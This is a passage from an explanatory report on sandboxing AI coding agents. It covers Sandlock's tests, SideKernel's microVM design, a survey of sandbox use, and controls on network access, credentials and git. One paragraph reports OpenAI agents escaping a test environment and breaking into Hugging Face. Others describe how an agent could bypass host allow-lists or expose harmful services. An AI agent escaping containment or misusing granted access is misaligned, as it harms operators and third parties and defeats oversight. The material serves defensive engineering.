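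There is less evidence for Sandlock's security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders and connecting to a host that wasn't on the permitted list, and all ten had the intended result. These checks show that the rules work in ordinary use, but none was a serious attempt to break out, and Wang and Zheng had built the system themselves. Sandlock shares the host's kernel, and its threat model excludes kernel flaws such as Copy Fail. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

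### SideKernel and how few people use a sandbox

*SideKernel*, by Dimitrios Prasakis, runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac. When the user starts SideKernel in a project folder, it boots a small Linux guest that can read and write that folder. The agent and all its tools run inside the guest, so the boundary also covers the file tools and hooks that Claude Code's own sandbox leaves out. A proxy on the Mac adds the user's Claude credentials to requests. The guest holds those credentials only if the user first logs in there, and then only briefly. The user has to approve the transfer of any other file the agent needs from the Mac.

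Prasakis tested SideKernel and four similar products for 23 features, including file sharing and network control. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12 each. He derived the tests from complaints that SideKernel was designed to address, and scored them himself. Each test counts equally, whether it concerns pasting an image or restricting the network.

SideKernel has no list of permitted hosts. Its network switch either leaves all outside connections open or blocks everything except Claude's own service. Unlike the other four products, SideKernel therefore can't enforce a policy page. It also makes any network port the agent opens available on the Mac, and Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to expose harmful services there.

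*SideKernel* doesn't report start-up times or memory measurements, so research on other microVMs is the best guide to its start-up time and memory use. The drawbacks it reports concern daily use. For example, a Linux guest can't test a native Mac application, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

Prasakis also surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Claude Code was the most common, with 59 users, followed by Codex with 26 and GitHub Copilot with 23. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had 13.

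| Use of an isolation environment | People | Share of agent users |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2 per cent |
| Used one but stopped | 7 | 10.3 per cent |
| Never used one | 35 | 51.5 per cent |

Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort in their case. Current and former users complained most often about having to set up their tools again and about getting the network to work.

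Prasakis recruited participants for this informal survey through his own contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and a university course. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so he expects isolation environments to be less common in the wider population. Seven of those who had "never used" one said that their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. If all seven had it switched on, 33 of the 68 people (49 per cent) had some protection. But Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may have had none.

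Default settings probably matter more than features, because users who have never considered a sandbox won't compare products and will get whatever protection their agent starts with.

### Misuse of access the agent was given

Researchers and AI developers test whether models can escape sandboxes. *SideKernel* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

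Even a flawless sandbox has to let a coding agent read and change code, and usually contact some outside services. Anthropic points out that any permitted network connection can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can damage its code. No kernel can prevent this, because it can't distinguish a useful upload from a harmful one to the same address.

Many developers would put github.com on the list of allowed hosts, since their code is there, but this also lets the agent send data to other people's accounts. The proxy that enforces the list doesn't look inside encrypted traffic by default, so it has to rely on the host name that a program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program might use this to reach a host that isn't on the list. Users who need a stronger guarantee can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

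Credentials raise a similar difficulty. Claude Code can hide an access token from the agent's commands:

1. The harness gives the command a meaningless placeholder instead of the real token.
2. The command puts the placeholder in its request, as it would the token.
3. The proxy checks that the request is going to a permitted host, replaces the placeholder with the token and sends the request on.

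A command therefore can't print the real token or send it to another host, but it can still use the token's rights. If the token permits deleting a project, a command can send the deletion request, and the proxy will supply the token.

To limit that kind of misuse, the operator has to give the agent narrower access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how Claude Code does this for git when it runs on Anthropic's servers. The agent gets a credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each git operation, for instance to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the branch chosen for the task, and then adds the real token. A misbehaving agent can damage that branch but can't use the credential to overwrite the main version of the code.

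Sandlock can make similar distinctions for web requests, because its rules can specify a method and a path as well as a host. For example, an operator could let the agent read a project's list of reported bugs but not delete anything. For these rules to work on encrypted requests, the agent's programs must accept a certificate from Sandlock's proxy.

Access can also be limited in time. Codex's cloud service runs each task in two phases. In the first, set-up programs can use the network and the user's secrets, such as passwords, to install what the project needs. The service then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This prevents the agent from misusing the secrets, but also from using them for legitimate work.

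Review is the remaining control on changes to the code itself. OpenAI advises users to have the agent work on a separate branch and to read its changes before accepting them. Review should include build scripts and tests, which may later run outside the sandbox. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it also logs the agent's actions so that staff can investigate afterwards.
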